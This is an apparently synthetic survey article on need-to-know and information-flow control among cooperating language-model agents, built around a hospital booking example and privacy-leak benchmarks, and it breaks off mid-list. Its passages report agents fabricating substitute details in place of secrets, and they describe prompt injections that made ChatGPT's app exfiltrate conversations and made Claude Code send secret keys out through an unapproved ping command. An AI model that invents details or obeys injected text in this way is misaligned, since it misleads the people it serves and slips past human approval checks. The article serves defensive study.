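# Compartmentalization and need-to-know between cooperating language model agents

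## What need-to-know means when the parties are language models

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing information among the people or programs that share a job, so that each holds only a part of it. Need-to-know is the rule for dividing it, under which each party receives only the facts it needs to do its own task. The rule comes from military security. Engineers now face the same problem of deciding who should know what in teams of software agents built on large language models.

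A language model takes in text and produces text. Its context is all the text it can see when it writes, including the user's request, the developer's instructions, documents and earlier replies. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a database search or an email account. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a loop in which the model thinks about its goal, takes a step, looks at the result and repeats until it has finished. When the job is large, one agent (the orchestrator) may divide it among subagents, each usually with its own context. The agents then share facts through messages, summaries and shared memory, a store where one agent leaves notes that others read, perhaps weeks later.

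Delegation could help secrecy, because a new subagent starts with no information about the user. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a design based on this, in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and the system starts a new model instance for each task, gives it only the data it needs and shuts it down afterwards. Designers don't have to restrict data this way, though, and the easiest way to brief a subagent is to give it everything the orchestrator has.

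Suppose a patient asks a hospital's assistant to book a glasses fitting at an optician's shop, and four agents handle the request. The orchestrator receives it and assigns the work. The records agent can read the patient's medical file, which shows that the patient has chemotherapy every second Tuesday. The calendar agent keeps the patient's diary. The booking agent belongs to the optician, and the hospital controls neither its instructions nor its logs. The orchestrator, the calendar agent and the booking agent need only a time when the patient can come. The chemotherapy is the protected fact, which these three agents must neither be told nor infer. Its compartment, the set of agents, memory and tools that may hold it, contains the records agent and the medical file.

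An agent scheduling a meeting could reply "Thursday the 12th at ten" or "Any day except the 3rd, the 17th and the 31st". Either reply is enough to schedule the meeting, but the second also reveals that the unavailable dates are two weeks apart.

### Why a model is unlike an ordinary program

If the hospital used conventional software, a programmer could read the code and confirm that the treatment field never reaches the outgoing message. This check isn't possible with a language model, because any text in its context may influence any text it writes, and no record shows which text did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, attributes the difficulty to the way a model processes trusted and untrusted material together as one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words). Tracking one source's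 information through the model is still a research problem. For example, the records agent might write that Thursday is best because the patient will have more energy by then, which hints at the treatment even though nobody programmed the agent to give a reason.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, also point out that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, so a guard that correctly refuses access 99% of the time still lets an attacker through the other 1%. They note that a developer can list the permissions an ordinary app requires in advance because its purpose is fixed, whereas an agent's purpose depends on what the user asks. A browser agent asked to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, needs to reach that issue and write in its comment box. If it is then asked to summarize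 the issue, it needs different access. Someone therefore has to decide again for each task who needs to know what, often when the context already contains text from strangers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and put enforcement outside it, in a reference monitor, which is ordinary code that checks every message or tool call against a policy. The argument is persuasive for actions, since a monitor can reliably refuse to send anything to an unknown address. It is much harder for a monitor to judge whether a harmless-looking sentence to a permitted address carries a secret, and to do that it needs some information about where the sentence came from.

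### Ideas from the age of shared computers

Computer scientists worked on these questions long before language models, when many users first began to share one machine. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles. One of these, least privilege, says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, and the paper gives the military need-to-know rule as an example. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage, and there are also fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Two of the other principles matter nearly as much here. Systems should deny access unless it has been permitted, so that a forgotten case ends in refusal, which somebody soon notices. Designers should also keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, since each one, such as a memory store common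 to all four agents in the hospital, could carry information between its users.

Least privilege limits what a program can reach, but not what it does with the information afterwards. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a series of MITRE Corporation reports that addressed this problem for classified information. In the refined model of Bell (1974), also titled *Secure Computer Systems*, a program may read objects only at or below its current security level, and may add to objects only at or above it. These rules are now known as "no read up" and "no write down". Bell restricted writing, through a rule the reports call the *-property (star-property), because a program that reads a secret file while writing to a public one might copy secret information into the public file, and the labels in the system would then be false. Since the rule prevents such copying, no one has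 to check whether it happened, which suits a component as opaque as a language model. But the rule is so strict that a records agent that has read the chemotherapy schedule could send the optician nothing, not even "Thursday at ten". Bell allowed exemptions for trusted subjects, provided someone first demonstrates that they will not mix information of different levels. It is hard to see how a language model could qualify, because it works by mixing what it reads.

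Security levels are ranked from low to high, but need-to-know can't be ranked this way, because a nurse and a payroll clerk each need information that the other shouldn't see. Denning described the general structure in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of classes with a partial order, in which any two classes have a lowest class above both. In Denning's example, the classes are combinations of medical, financial and criminal. Medical information may flow only to places whose class includes medical, and a mixture of medical and financial information only to places whose class includes both, so the label of a mixture can be computed from the labels of its parts. Denning also identified implicit flows, such as the one in the instruction "if *a* is 0, set *b* to 0", where *b* starts out as 1. Anyone who later sees *b* can tell whether *a* was 0, even if the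 assignment never ran. Likewise, if the calendar agent objects only to treatment days, its silence about any other day reveals that no treatment is scheduled then.

The most demanding definition of secrecy is noninterference, from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, let *w* be any sequence of commands, let *w′* be the same sequence with every command from the first group deleted, and let view(*u*, *w*) be the output that user *u* sees after *w*. Noninterference requires

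view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w′*)

for every *w* and for every *u* in the second group. Work on programming languages usually applies the idea to data: change the secret, and an unauthorized observer's view must stay the same. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) carries this over to language model agents as a game between twin worlds that differ in one private fact about the user. The observer knows the agent, the task and the possible values of the fact, and may perform any computation on what it sees. It may also send an agent of its own to ask questions, as when a store's assistant enquires about a customer's circumstances. Because a model's output varies between runs, the comparison has to be between the probabilities of what the observer might see, where Goguen and Meseguer could compare single outputs.

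Strict noninterference would forbid the hospital's task, because the appointment has to avoid the treatment days and so the times offered to the optician depend on the secret. The task therefore requires declassification, which is the deliberate, authorized release of secret information. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give two everyday examples. A statistician publishes the average of a list of secret salaries, and a login page that rejects a password reveals that the guess was wrong. They sort release policies by what the system releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. A policy that settles only one of these can fail through another. If a shop may log any four digits of a card number, and an attacker can choose which four at each purchase, the attacker can learn the whole number in a few purchases. An optician's agent that asks about one date after another for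 two months recovers the fortnightly treatment pattern in the same way.

Sabelfeld and Sands also describe a more exact standard, delimited release, which weakens noninterference only as much as the policy allows. In the hospital, if two medical histories lead to the same proposed appointment, the optician's agent must see exactly the same things in both cases. The chemotherapy may therefore affect the wording, the number of messages and the explanations only through its effect on the appointment.

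The hospital still needs a way to decide which releases are proper, and contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, addresses that. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, which govern what information people gather there and how they pass it on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates the norms of appropriateness with a medical setting, where it is fitting to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary. The recipient matters as much as the content. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* contrasts a doctor who shares health records with another doctor, which bothers few people, with a doctor who sells them to a marketing company, and quotes Nissenbaum's later formula that privacy is a right to "appropriate flow of personal information". So a rule that chemotherapy is always secret would be wrong. A dentist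 planning to extract a tooth would need to know about the treatment because it bears on the patient's safety, but the optician fitting glasses does not. Designers can use the theory to identify the right questions (whose information, from whom, to whom, on what terms), but somebody still has to answer them for each kind of task.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Need-to-know is a confidentiality rule that limits what may leave a compartment, whereas integrity concerns what may enter it and influence the agents there. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished unauthorized release of information from unauthorized modification, and observed that an intruder can alter data without seeing it.

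With language models, a failure of integrity often leads to a failure of confidentiality through prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in its data as if it were an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a document or website planted an instruction in the app's Memories feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. The attack broke integrity when it planted the instruction and confidentiality when the app sent the conversations, so a working defence at either point would have prevented the theft.

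Many defences protect only confidentiality or only integrity. The rules of Bell and LaPadula protect confidentiality but do not stop a forged note from reaching the records agent. The dual-model pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools while a quarantined model without tools reads risky data, mainly protects integrity. By itself, it does not keep the planning model from mentioning chemotherapy to the optician. Type systems, which reject a program before it runs if its data could flow the wrong way, can protect either property, depending on what their labels mean.

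### Three recipients

The agents in the hospital cooperate, and none of them is trying to learn the patient's secret. The secret can still reach three recipients who should not have it.

One risk is that an agent discloses information while trying to be helpful. Suppose the records agent has told the calendar agent why the patient's Tuesdays are blocked. The optician's agent asks whether the patient could manage a Tuesday after all, and the calendar agent explains why not. No attack was involved, and in most conversations the explanation would be good service. An instruction to be discreet may prevent the disclosure, but leaving the reason out of the calendar agent's context is certain to prevent it, provided that the agent cannot look the reason up or work it out.

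Another is an agent that a prompt injection has hijacked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping, a command for testing network connections. The developers required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, and the keys left the machine inside a request to look up a web address. Asking an agent to be discreet does little once it is following somebody else's instructions. The damage then depends on how much information the agent has and which channels it can use to send it out.

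The remaining recipient is whoever reads the logs, such as an engineer tracing a fault, a support contractor or another agent searching old transcripts. This reader sees messages that were meant to stay inside the hospital. Lahjouji and Colaco note that when models only answered questions, a developer could enforce privacy in one place by filtering the final answer. An agent also leaves information in its database queries, the rows they return, the arguments it passes to tools and the notes it writes to memory. Those notes can appear in a different user's session. The optician may receive only "Thursday at ten" while the log of how the agents chose that time contains the whole treatment plan.

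### Excess attacker accuracy

Checking a log for the word "chemotherapy" finds only the crudest leaks. A better test is whether an observer who reads the agents' messages can guess the protected fact more often than one who does not. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) defines such a measure under the name ExcessGain. As excess attacker accuracy it reads:

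excess attacker accuracy = accuracy with public output and internal messages − accuracy with public output alone

Suppose the hospital replays 200 bookings. In 100 of them the patient has chemotherapy on alternate Tuesdays, and in the other 100 something else fills those days. An observer who sees only the confirmed appointments guesses which kind each booking is and is right 110 times, or 55%. An observer who also sees the agents' messages is right 160 times, or 80%. The excess attacker accuracy is the difference, 25 percentage points.

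The subtraction isolates what the agents' messages add, so a low figure does not mean that the secret is safe. If the public confirmation includes a request for the optician to call the cancer ward, the observer may infer the secret correctly 95% of the time without the messages and 96% with them. The excess is only one percentage point because the confirmation already reveals the secret.

*Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* also defines a version for recipients with some legitimate access, which includes the information they are allowed to see on both sides of the subtraction. If the optician's agent is allowed to know that the patient tires easily, guesses based on that detail alone do not count against the messages. In either version, a result below zero means only that the test found no extra leakage. The result also depends on who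 does the guessing, since a weak observer may score zero on messages from which a stronger one could read the whole treatment schedule.

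## Where private context leaks when agents are only told to protect it

Before the hospital can limit what its agents share, someone has to list what each agent needs and every path a fact could take to reach it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) names seven such paths, which it calls channels, and tests how often private data escapes through them.

### Seven channels

The most obvious channel for a leak is the final output, which the user sees. Private data can also leak through the messages agents send each other, the arguments they pass to tools, the results they get back and the memory they share. The remaining channels are the system's logs, which often include the model's reasoning, and the files and records it stores. El Yagoubi and colleagues class messages and shared memory as internal channels because agents use them to coordinate. The other five cross the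 system's boundary, where ordinary security products can inspect them. In one healthcare workflow the team audited, a scheduling agent produced a clean appointment confirmation but sent a verification agent the patient's complete medical record.

The hospital can apply need-to-know to each channel. Suppose the calendar agent sends the records agent a list of free times, the records agent picks one that suits the treatment, and the orchestrator offers that time to the optician's booking agent. The table shows what each agent then needs to read or write.

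| Channel | Orchestrator | Records agent | Calendar agent | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | Time and place, to the patient | Nothing | Nothing | Name and time, to the shop's staff |
| Messages | One suitable time in; the same time out, with the patient's name | Free times in; one suitable time out | Free times out; booked time in | Name and proposed time in; yes or no out |
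| Tool arguments | None | Patient number and date range, to the medical file | Date range and booked time, to the diary | Name and time, to the shop's booking system |
| Tool results | None | Treatment dates | Free times | Free appointments at the shop |
| Shared memory | Booked time | Nothing | Booked time | No access |
| Logs | Booked time and when messages passed | Full record, open only to staff who may read the medical file | Free times and booked time | Name and time |
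| Files and stored records | Appointment letter | None | Diary entry for the fitting | Shop's appointment record |

The treatment dates appear in only two cells, both in the records agent's column. Even that agent needs only the dates, so the medical file should not return the diagnosis or drug names. The plan can still fail before any agent sends a message. The calendar agent already has the protected fact if the patient has written "chemo" in the diary, and the orchestrator has it if the request includes "not the day after my chemo". Booking a dentist would require a different table, since the dentist's agent needs to know about the treatment.

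### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a vault of private fields (median 29) and an allowed list of the fields the task requires (median three). A field went on the allowed list only if both specialists who rated it thought the task definitely or probably needed it. The team ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After they dropped 21 failed runs, 4,979 paired records, or traces, remained.

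To find leaks, they searched for planted marker strings, then for recognizable formats such as social security numbers, and finally had a language model judge whether a text conveyed a private field in other words. Rewordings that the two simpler searches had missed made up 82% of the leaks they classified. On a separate test set, the judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. They counted a run as leaking through a channel if at least one forbidden field appeared there.

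| Channel | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | does not exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | not measured | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

When the work was divided among agents, the final output leaked less often. The division itself may not be the cause, because the coordinator also received a more structured task description, which El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest could have shortened its answers. But the messages between agents leaked so often that the share of runs with a leak anywhere rose from 43.2% to 68.9%. In 41.7% of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output did not. *AgentLeak* describes this figure as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss, which understates the problem, because these runs make up about 61% of the runs that leaked. A hospital that checked only its appointment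 confirmations would miss about three in five leaking runs.

Every run that leaked through shared memory also leaked in a message or in the output. The team checked tool arguments and logs on a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of these scenarios, depending on the model, and private data appeared in the logs even more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in tool arguments in 74% of scenarios and in logs in 85%, so it sometimes wrote about a private fact in its reasoning and then left it out of the tool call. The team covered tool results and stored files only in a small demonstration.

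Half the scenarios contained no attack, and in those runs messages leaked 69.3% of the time, slightly more than the average. The agents passed on whole task descriptions because another agent might find them useful.

The models, however, all date from 2024: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large, so 68.8% is a poor guide to what a current model would do. The finding that messages leaked more than final outputs probably applies to newer models better than that figure does, because it held for all five models and in all four fields of work.

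### Whether sharing inside one organization is a leak

These rates also depend on *AgentLeak*'s strict definition of a leak. If the coordinator tells the worker a diagnosis that the task does not require, the paper counts that as a leak, even though both agents belong to the same organization and no outsider reads the message.

El Yagoubi and colleagues defend the rule on security and legal grounds. A fact in a message or in memory can end up in a log by accident, stay there longer than anyone intended, or be read by an attacker who takes over one agent. The European Union's data protection regulation, the "minimum necessary" standard in American health privacy law and Quebec's Law 25 all, on a strict reading, limit the use of personal data inside an organization as well as its release. The researchers say they mainly measured violations of a minimal-sharing policy, which they distinguish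 from a higher risk of a breach and from an actual breach. They leave each organization to decide how much to trust its own agents and logs.

The rule is right for need-to-know, which has always applied to colleagues. A payroll clerk who reads a patient's file violates need-to-know even if the clerk tells nobody. But in a single percentage, a diagnosis that one hospital agent sends to another in a message deleted a minute later counts the same as one stored for years in a file that a contractor can open. It would help to report separately who could read each leak and for how long.

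Whether a leak can be contained depends partly on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organization governs every agent, those in which several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. *AgentLeak* tests the first kind. The glasses fitting is a mixture, because the hospital runs three of the agents and the optician runs the fourth. If the records agent tells the calendar agent too much, the hospital can still delete the message and restrict the log, but it can't do either once the message has reached the optician.

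### What a framework gives a subagent by default

Most developers build agents on a framework, which is ready-made code for delegation, tools and memory. When an orchestrator creates a subagent, the framework may copy the whole conversation into the subagent's context, pass only a written brief, or let both agents read and write shared state. This choice often determines what the subagent knows before anyone has thought about privacy.

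El Yagoubi and colleagues examined several frameworks and found that broad sharing was normal. In CrewAI, where developers give each agent a role and agents delegate to one another, messages carried the full task context. LangChain passed full context to tools. AutoGPT relied on persistent memory that any step could read, and in MetaGPT every agent in the workflow could see every role's messages. None of these had a built-in way to intercept messages between agents or to check what an agent wrote to memory.

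Those descriptions apply to particular releases (CrewAI 0.83, LangChain 0.1, AutoGPT 0.5 and MetaGPT 0.8), and defaults can change with any update. A team should record what its own version puts into a subagent's context and compare that with its need-to-know table. A written brief can also leak private details, because the orchestrator that writes it may have the chemotherapy in its own context and include it as helpful background.

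In a sample of attack-free runs, messages leaked 28% to 35% of the time across the four frameworks, about half the rate in the main experiment. *AgentLeak* attributes the difference to the attacks included in the main experiment. That can't be right, because the main experiment's attack-free runs leaked in 69.3% of cases. The lower figures may come from easier tasks or a different test setup, and they are weak evidence for ranking the frameworks.

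### Telling the agents to be discreet

The easiest control to add is a sentence in each agent's instructions asking it to protect private information. *AgentLeak* tests this on a set of attack-free scenarios chosen to provoke disclosure. The instruction cut leaks in the final output from 48% of runs to 19%, but leaks in internal messages and shared memory fell only from 31% to 29%. A likely reason is that models associate privacy with strangers and treat fellow agents as entitled to the information. A filter on the final output cut leaks there to 1% but had no effect on internal messages or shared memory.

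In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the instruction and the length of the conversation, both of which might affect what an agent leaks. They invented ten people, each with about 147 personal facts about matters such as health, money and housing, and gave each person an agent that knew those facts. One agent then contacted another about an everyday task, such as negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 had already labelled whether sharing each fact would be appropriate for each task. Pairing the people across 49 tasks produced 4,410 situations.

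The agents worked under three kinds of instruction. One gave no guidance on privacy. A privacy prompt told the agent to consider who was disclosing a fact, who would receive it and for what task, and to include it only if the person could reasonably expect that use. A task-first prompt stressed success above all, though it also asked the agent not to share anything unnecessary or private. The table gives the share of inappropriate facts that agents stated in full, after one turn of conversation and after six. (The paper's own table prints these rates ten times too high, and the values here agree with its text.)

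| Model | No guidance, 1 turn | No guidance, 6 turns | Privacy prompt, 1 turn | Privacy prompt, 6 turns | Task-first, 1 turn | Task-first, 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.58% | 4.95% | 1.89% | 2.80% | 2.11% | 4.53% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 2.39% | 2.36% | 2.05% | 1.98% | 2.74% | 2.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55% | 0.77% | 0.54% | 0.80% | 0.65% | 0.89% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that leakage can triple as a conversation grows from one turn to six, but it tripled only for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and stayed about the same for the larger Qwen model. They report that the privacy prompt cut leakage by an average of about 61% across seven models. In the six-turn conversations, however, it cut leakage by only 43% for one model and 16% for another, and leakage rose slightly for Llama.

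The percentages look small because the agents had so much to leak. If 100 of a person's facts are inappropriate for a task, a rate of 4.95% means about five leak. Most leaks came early, with the rate per turn peaking in the first or second turn for nearly every model and then falling. A control that starts working only after several exchanges would therefore be too late to prevent most of them.

*Loose Lips* also compares leakage with how much of the necessary information each agent shared. Averaged over the prompts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct shared about 40% of what the tasks needed and leaked 3.6% of what it should have withheld, whereas Llama 3.1 8B shared 26% and leaked 0.9%. None of the seven models shared a lot and leaked little, so a model that appears discreet may just be saying less about everything. The privacy prompt seems to improve judgement a little, since on average it lowered leakage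 without lowering how much necessary information the agents shared.

### Newer and stronger models

All the models in *Loose Lips* are openly available and fairly small, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Stronger models might follow the same instruction better, and several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on this.

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. In its 7,852 test cases, an agent holds a private document, a task and a privacy policy, and talks to an outside model that tries to obtain both the facts the task requires and the facts the policy protects. Current frontier models withheld over 99% of the protected facts, and GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did so while still sharing most of what the task required. The weakest small models leaked over half, although people often choose small models to keep private data on their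 own computers. Some of these models improved considerably with a step that checks each flow of information before the model replies. Ministral-3-3B, for example, went from withholding 48% of the protected facts to withholding 76%.

How the outside model asked for information affected leakage more than the kind of policy did. Agents resisted direct requests fairly well and did worst against a series of yes-or-no questions, such as an optician's agent might ask about one date after another.

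*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favourable results from negotiations among three to seven agents over matters such as funding and admissions. GPT-5 still leaked 25.0% of the private items when its instructions listed what to keep secret and the penalties for disclosure, compared with 35.1% when it had to work out for itself what was private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7% and 56.0% respectively.

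Leakage by frontier models was under 1% in *POLAR-Bench* but 25% in the benchmark by Juneja and colleagues. The models in *POLAR-Bench* are newer, which may explain part of the gap, but the difference in scoring explains more. Juneja and colleagues counted hints as leaks, and full disclosures by GPT-5 under explicit instructions came to only 5.0%. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues searched the transcript for the protected values themselves, and they acknowledge that this misses paraphrases. Since 82% of the classified leaks in *AgentLeak* were rewordings, the true rate for frontier models in *POLAR-Bench* could be well above 1%.

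The tasks also differ. *POLAR-Bench* lists the facts an agent should share separately from those it should withhold, so an agent can do well by sharing only the facts on the first list. In *MAGPIE*, the secret affects what the agent has to negotiate for. One company needs a power connection within 24 months or its investors will withdraw, and its agent has to argue for speed without giving the reason. The calendar agent has the same problem whenever it must decline a Tuesday meeting for a private reason.

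*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had two agents with different owners work towards a shared product, such as a schedule, while each had to keep its owner's secrets. The agents completed the task and kept every secret in 54% of runs when GPT-5.1 started the conversation, and in 30% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The lower figure reflects trouble with the task as much as with privacy, because even with no secrets to keep, runs started by Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the task only 51% of the time, against 82% for GPT-5.1.

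Instructions did make a difference. When Park and colleagues removed the privacy instruction, the share of runs that kept every secret fell by 14 percentage points. Asking the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not help, and the share fell by about one point. They describe three ways in which the agents failed:

- Some disclosed a secret almost at once. About 75% of the worst-scoring messages were among an agent's first three.
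- Some became so vague that the partner kept asking for clarification and the work stalled, a pattern in about 35% of the cases sampled.
- Some invented a detail to put in place of the one they could not give. Invented details accounted for 41% of the task failures sampled.

A test that measures only secrecy can easily miss the last failure. A calendar agent that may not mention a patient's Tuesday chemotherapy might tell the optician that the patient works on Tuesdays. This leaks no medical fact, but the optician may then offer an appointment on Tuesday evening, a few hours after the treatment.

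The scheduling test in *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the hospital's problem. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, arranged a series of five meetings, each requiring three of them to attend. Some calendar entries were sensitive, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. The instructions told agents not to share an event's details with anyone not taking part in it. *CalBench* reports no observed leaks of these descriptions across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

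The agents did reveal when their users were busy. After each meeting, Zou and colleagues asked every agent how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counted only changes towards the truth. A slot adds half a point if the observer goes from having no idea to being certain. Average scores ranged from 3.5 for Llama 4 Maverick to 19.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers treat these scores as lower bounds because a separate model that read the messages found more leakage. Some leakage is unavoidable, since nobody can arrange a meeting without revealing some availability. But an observer who combines the answers can infer the chemotherapy patient's secret from the pattern of busy days.

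Agents can also cause problems by withholding information that their colleagues need and are allowed to know, as GPT-5.4 Mini did. The instructions barred agents from giving exact figures for how disruptive moving an event would be, but allowed them to say that a time was difficult. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned such difficulties 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models. When some events were more disruptive to move than others, its games also had the most uneven division of the burden. Llama 4 Maverick combined the least leakage with the most even division in those games, so protecting private information doesn't have to make the division less fair.

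### The case for relying on judgement

A fixed rule can only cover circumstances that its author foresaw. If the hospital blocks every mention of chemotherapy, its agents will one day fail to warn a dentist. It can add exceptions for dentists, for anaesthetists, and for a travel insurer when the patient has asked for a quote that covers the treatment, but there will always be another case. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent with permission to share a piece of data must still decide whether it should do so in the situation at hand. A language model can at least take into account who is asking, why, and what the patient would expect.

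*POLAR-Bench* offers some evidence that strong models can follow privacy policies that require interpretation. Its policies range from a list of named fields to broad categories, conditions ("share medications only if asked by a clinician"), coarser answers (the country but not the city) and rules that compete with the task. The performance of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 barely changed as the policies required more interpretation.

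Rigid controls have also reduced task success. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that masked every vault field not allowed in a given channel. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents had a legitimate reason to share. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, a ban on sharing any sensitive data between agents reduced task success to between 35% and 65%. An agent with good judgement could in principle have shared only the facts the task needed.

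An agent's judgement about what to share depends on what it believes about the other party, and an outsider can lie. In one of the attacks in *POLAR-Bench*, the outside model poses as an auditor or a clinician. A policy of sharing information only with doctors fails if an optician's agent can satisfy it by claiming to be a doctor, whereas ordinary code can check which organization an agent belongs to.

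Even an agent that withholds the protected fact 99% of the time will disclose it in about 100 of every 10,000 bookings. These failures may not be random, because yes-or-no questions get agents to disclose the fact more often than direct questions do, and anyone can learn to ask them.

The third difficulty is that the encouraging results come from agents dealing with outsiders. In *POLAR-Bench*, *MAGPIE*, *PAC-BENCH* and *CalBench*, each agent talks to an agent with a different owner, so it has an obvious reason to be careful. Only *AgentLeak* tests whether an instruction restrains what agents tell colleagues inside one organization. In its tests on models from 2024, the instruction reduced these leaks by two percentage points. Current models may do better, but success with outsiders is not good evidence that they do, since the instruction also reduced leaks in the older models' final outputs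 far more than in their messages to colleagues.

The hospital has to rely on the judgement of some agents more than others. The records agent needs the treatment dates to do its job, so the hospital has little choice but to trust its discretion to some extent, for example over what to tell a dentist. The calendar agent doesn't need the dates, so the hospital can keep them out of its context.

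## Labelling data and tracking it through agents

The hospital can keep the treatment dates away from most of its agents, but at least one agent has to work with them, and whatever it writes afterwards may reveal something about them. Taint tracking can control that text. Software outside the model attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to everything computed from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves the system. A careless or hijacked model can't switch this off, because the model never handles the labels.

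### From source to sink

A source is a point where labelled data enters the system, such as the tool that reads the medical file. The simplest useful label for need-to-know is a reader set, a list of the parties allowed to see the data. Someone has to decide who is on the list. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) count an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but acknowledge that other people may have seen it too. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) note that office software such as Google Workspace and SharePoint already classifies documents, and suggest giving any unlabelled document the most restrictive label.

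Tracking cannot correct a wrong label. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as public unless the developer chooses otherwise, which is sensible for most requests. In the hospital it would be a mistake, because a patient who writes "not the day after my chemo" would enter the protected fact with a label that lets everyone read it.

When labelled data enter the same context, their labels combine. Suppose the records agent sends the calendar agent a list of dates to avoid, without the reason, and the optician's booking agent sends it a list of free appointments. The calendar agent compares the two lists and writes a reply.

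| Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Dates to avoid, from the records agent | records, calendar |
| Free appointments, from the booking agent | calendar, booking |
| Anything the calendar agent writes after seeing both | calendar |

The last row contains only the parties that appear on both lists:

{records, calendar} ∩ {calendar, booking} = {calendar}

The reference monitor checks data at sinks, the points where data leaves the system or takes effect. When the calendar agent tries to send the booking agent "Thursday the 12th at ten", the monitor blocks the message because the booking agent is not in the set {calendar}. The calendar agent can't report the result to the orchestrator either, because the orchestrator is also outside the set, even though it is on the calendar agent's own side.

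The monitor made this decision without looking at the wording, so paraphrases and hints get the same label as a direct quotation. A filter that searches for "chemotherapy" would miss any that avoid the word. But a harmless appointment time also gets the same label as the treatment schedule. If the hospital wants the booking to go ahead, it has to add a declassification rule, such as ordinary code that releases one date and time in a fixed format and nothing else.

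An integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data. Combining two pieces of data takes the union of their lists, since anyone on either list could have influenced the result. A simpler version has just two values, trusted and untrusted, and one untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted. Costa and colleagues check tool calls using both integrity labels and confidentiality labels, which list who may read the data. An agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader, and it may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The reader check alone does not stop a prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent can still send data only to parties allowed to see it.

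### Label creep

The rule that a model's output inherits every label in its context is cautious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that it is the only safe default for now, because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of the context shaped the output.

Under this rule, each new document can remove readers from the context's label but never add them. Suppose the calendar agent, still in the same conversation, has to tell the booking agent that the hospital car park is closed on Friday. The monitor blocks this message too, because the dates to avoid are still in the context. After reading enough documents, the agent may be unable to write to anybody. This build-up of restrictions is called label creep. It also affects trust labels, since one web page from a stranger makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. A fresh context starts with a clean label, so a team of agents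 with separate contexts has less label creep than one agent that does everything.

Finer labels help a little. A developer can label web text by the site it came from, or label each field of a record separately so that an agent that needs only a patient's phone number doesn't pick up the diagnosis's label. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nothing in a model's context marks which parts should share a label. Finer labels make little difference once the restricted text is in the context.

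### Hiding data in variables

Costa and colleagues' answer is to keep restrictive text out of the context in the first place. Their agent, FIDES, is one of several built on information-flow control, along with CaMeL and *APPA* (2026). It has a planner, the model that decides which tool to call next, and a memory that the planner cannot read directly. When a tool returns a result, FIDES handles it as follows:

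1. It compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the planner's context.
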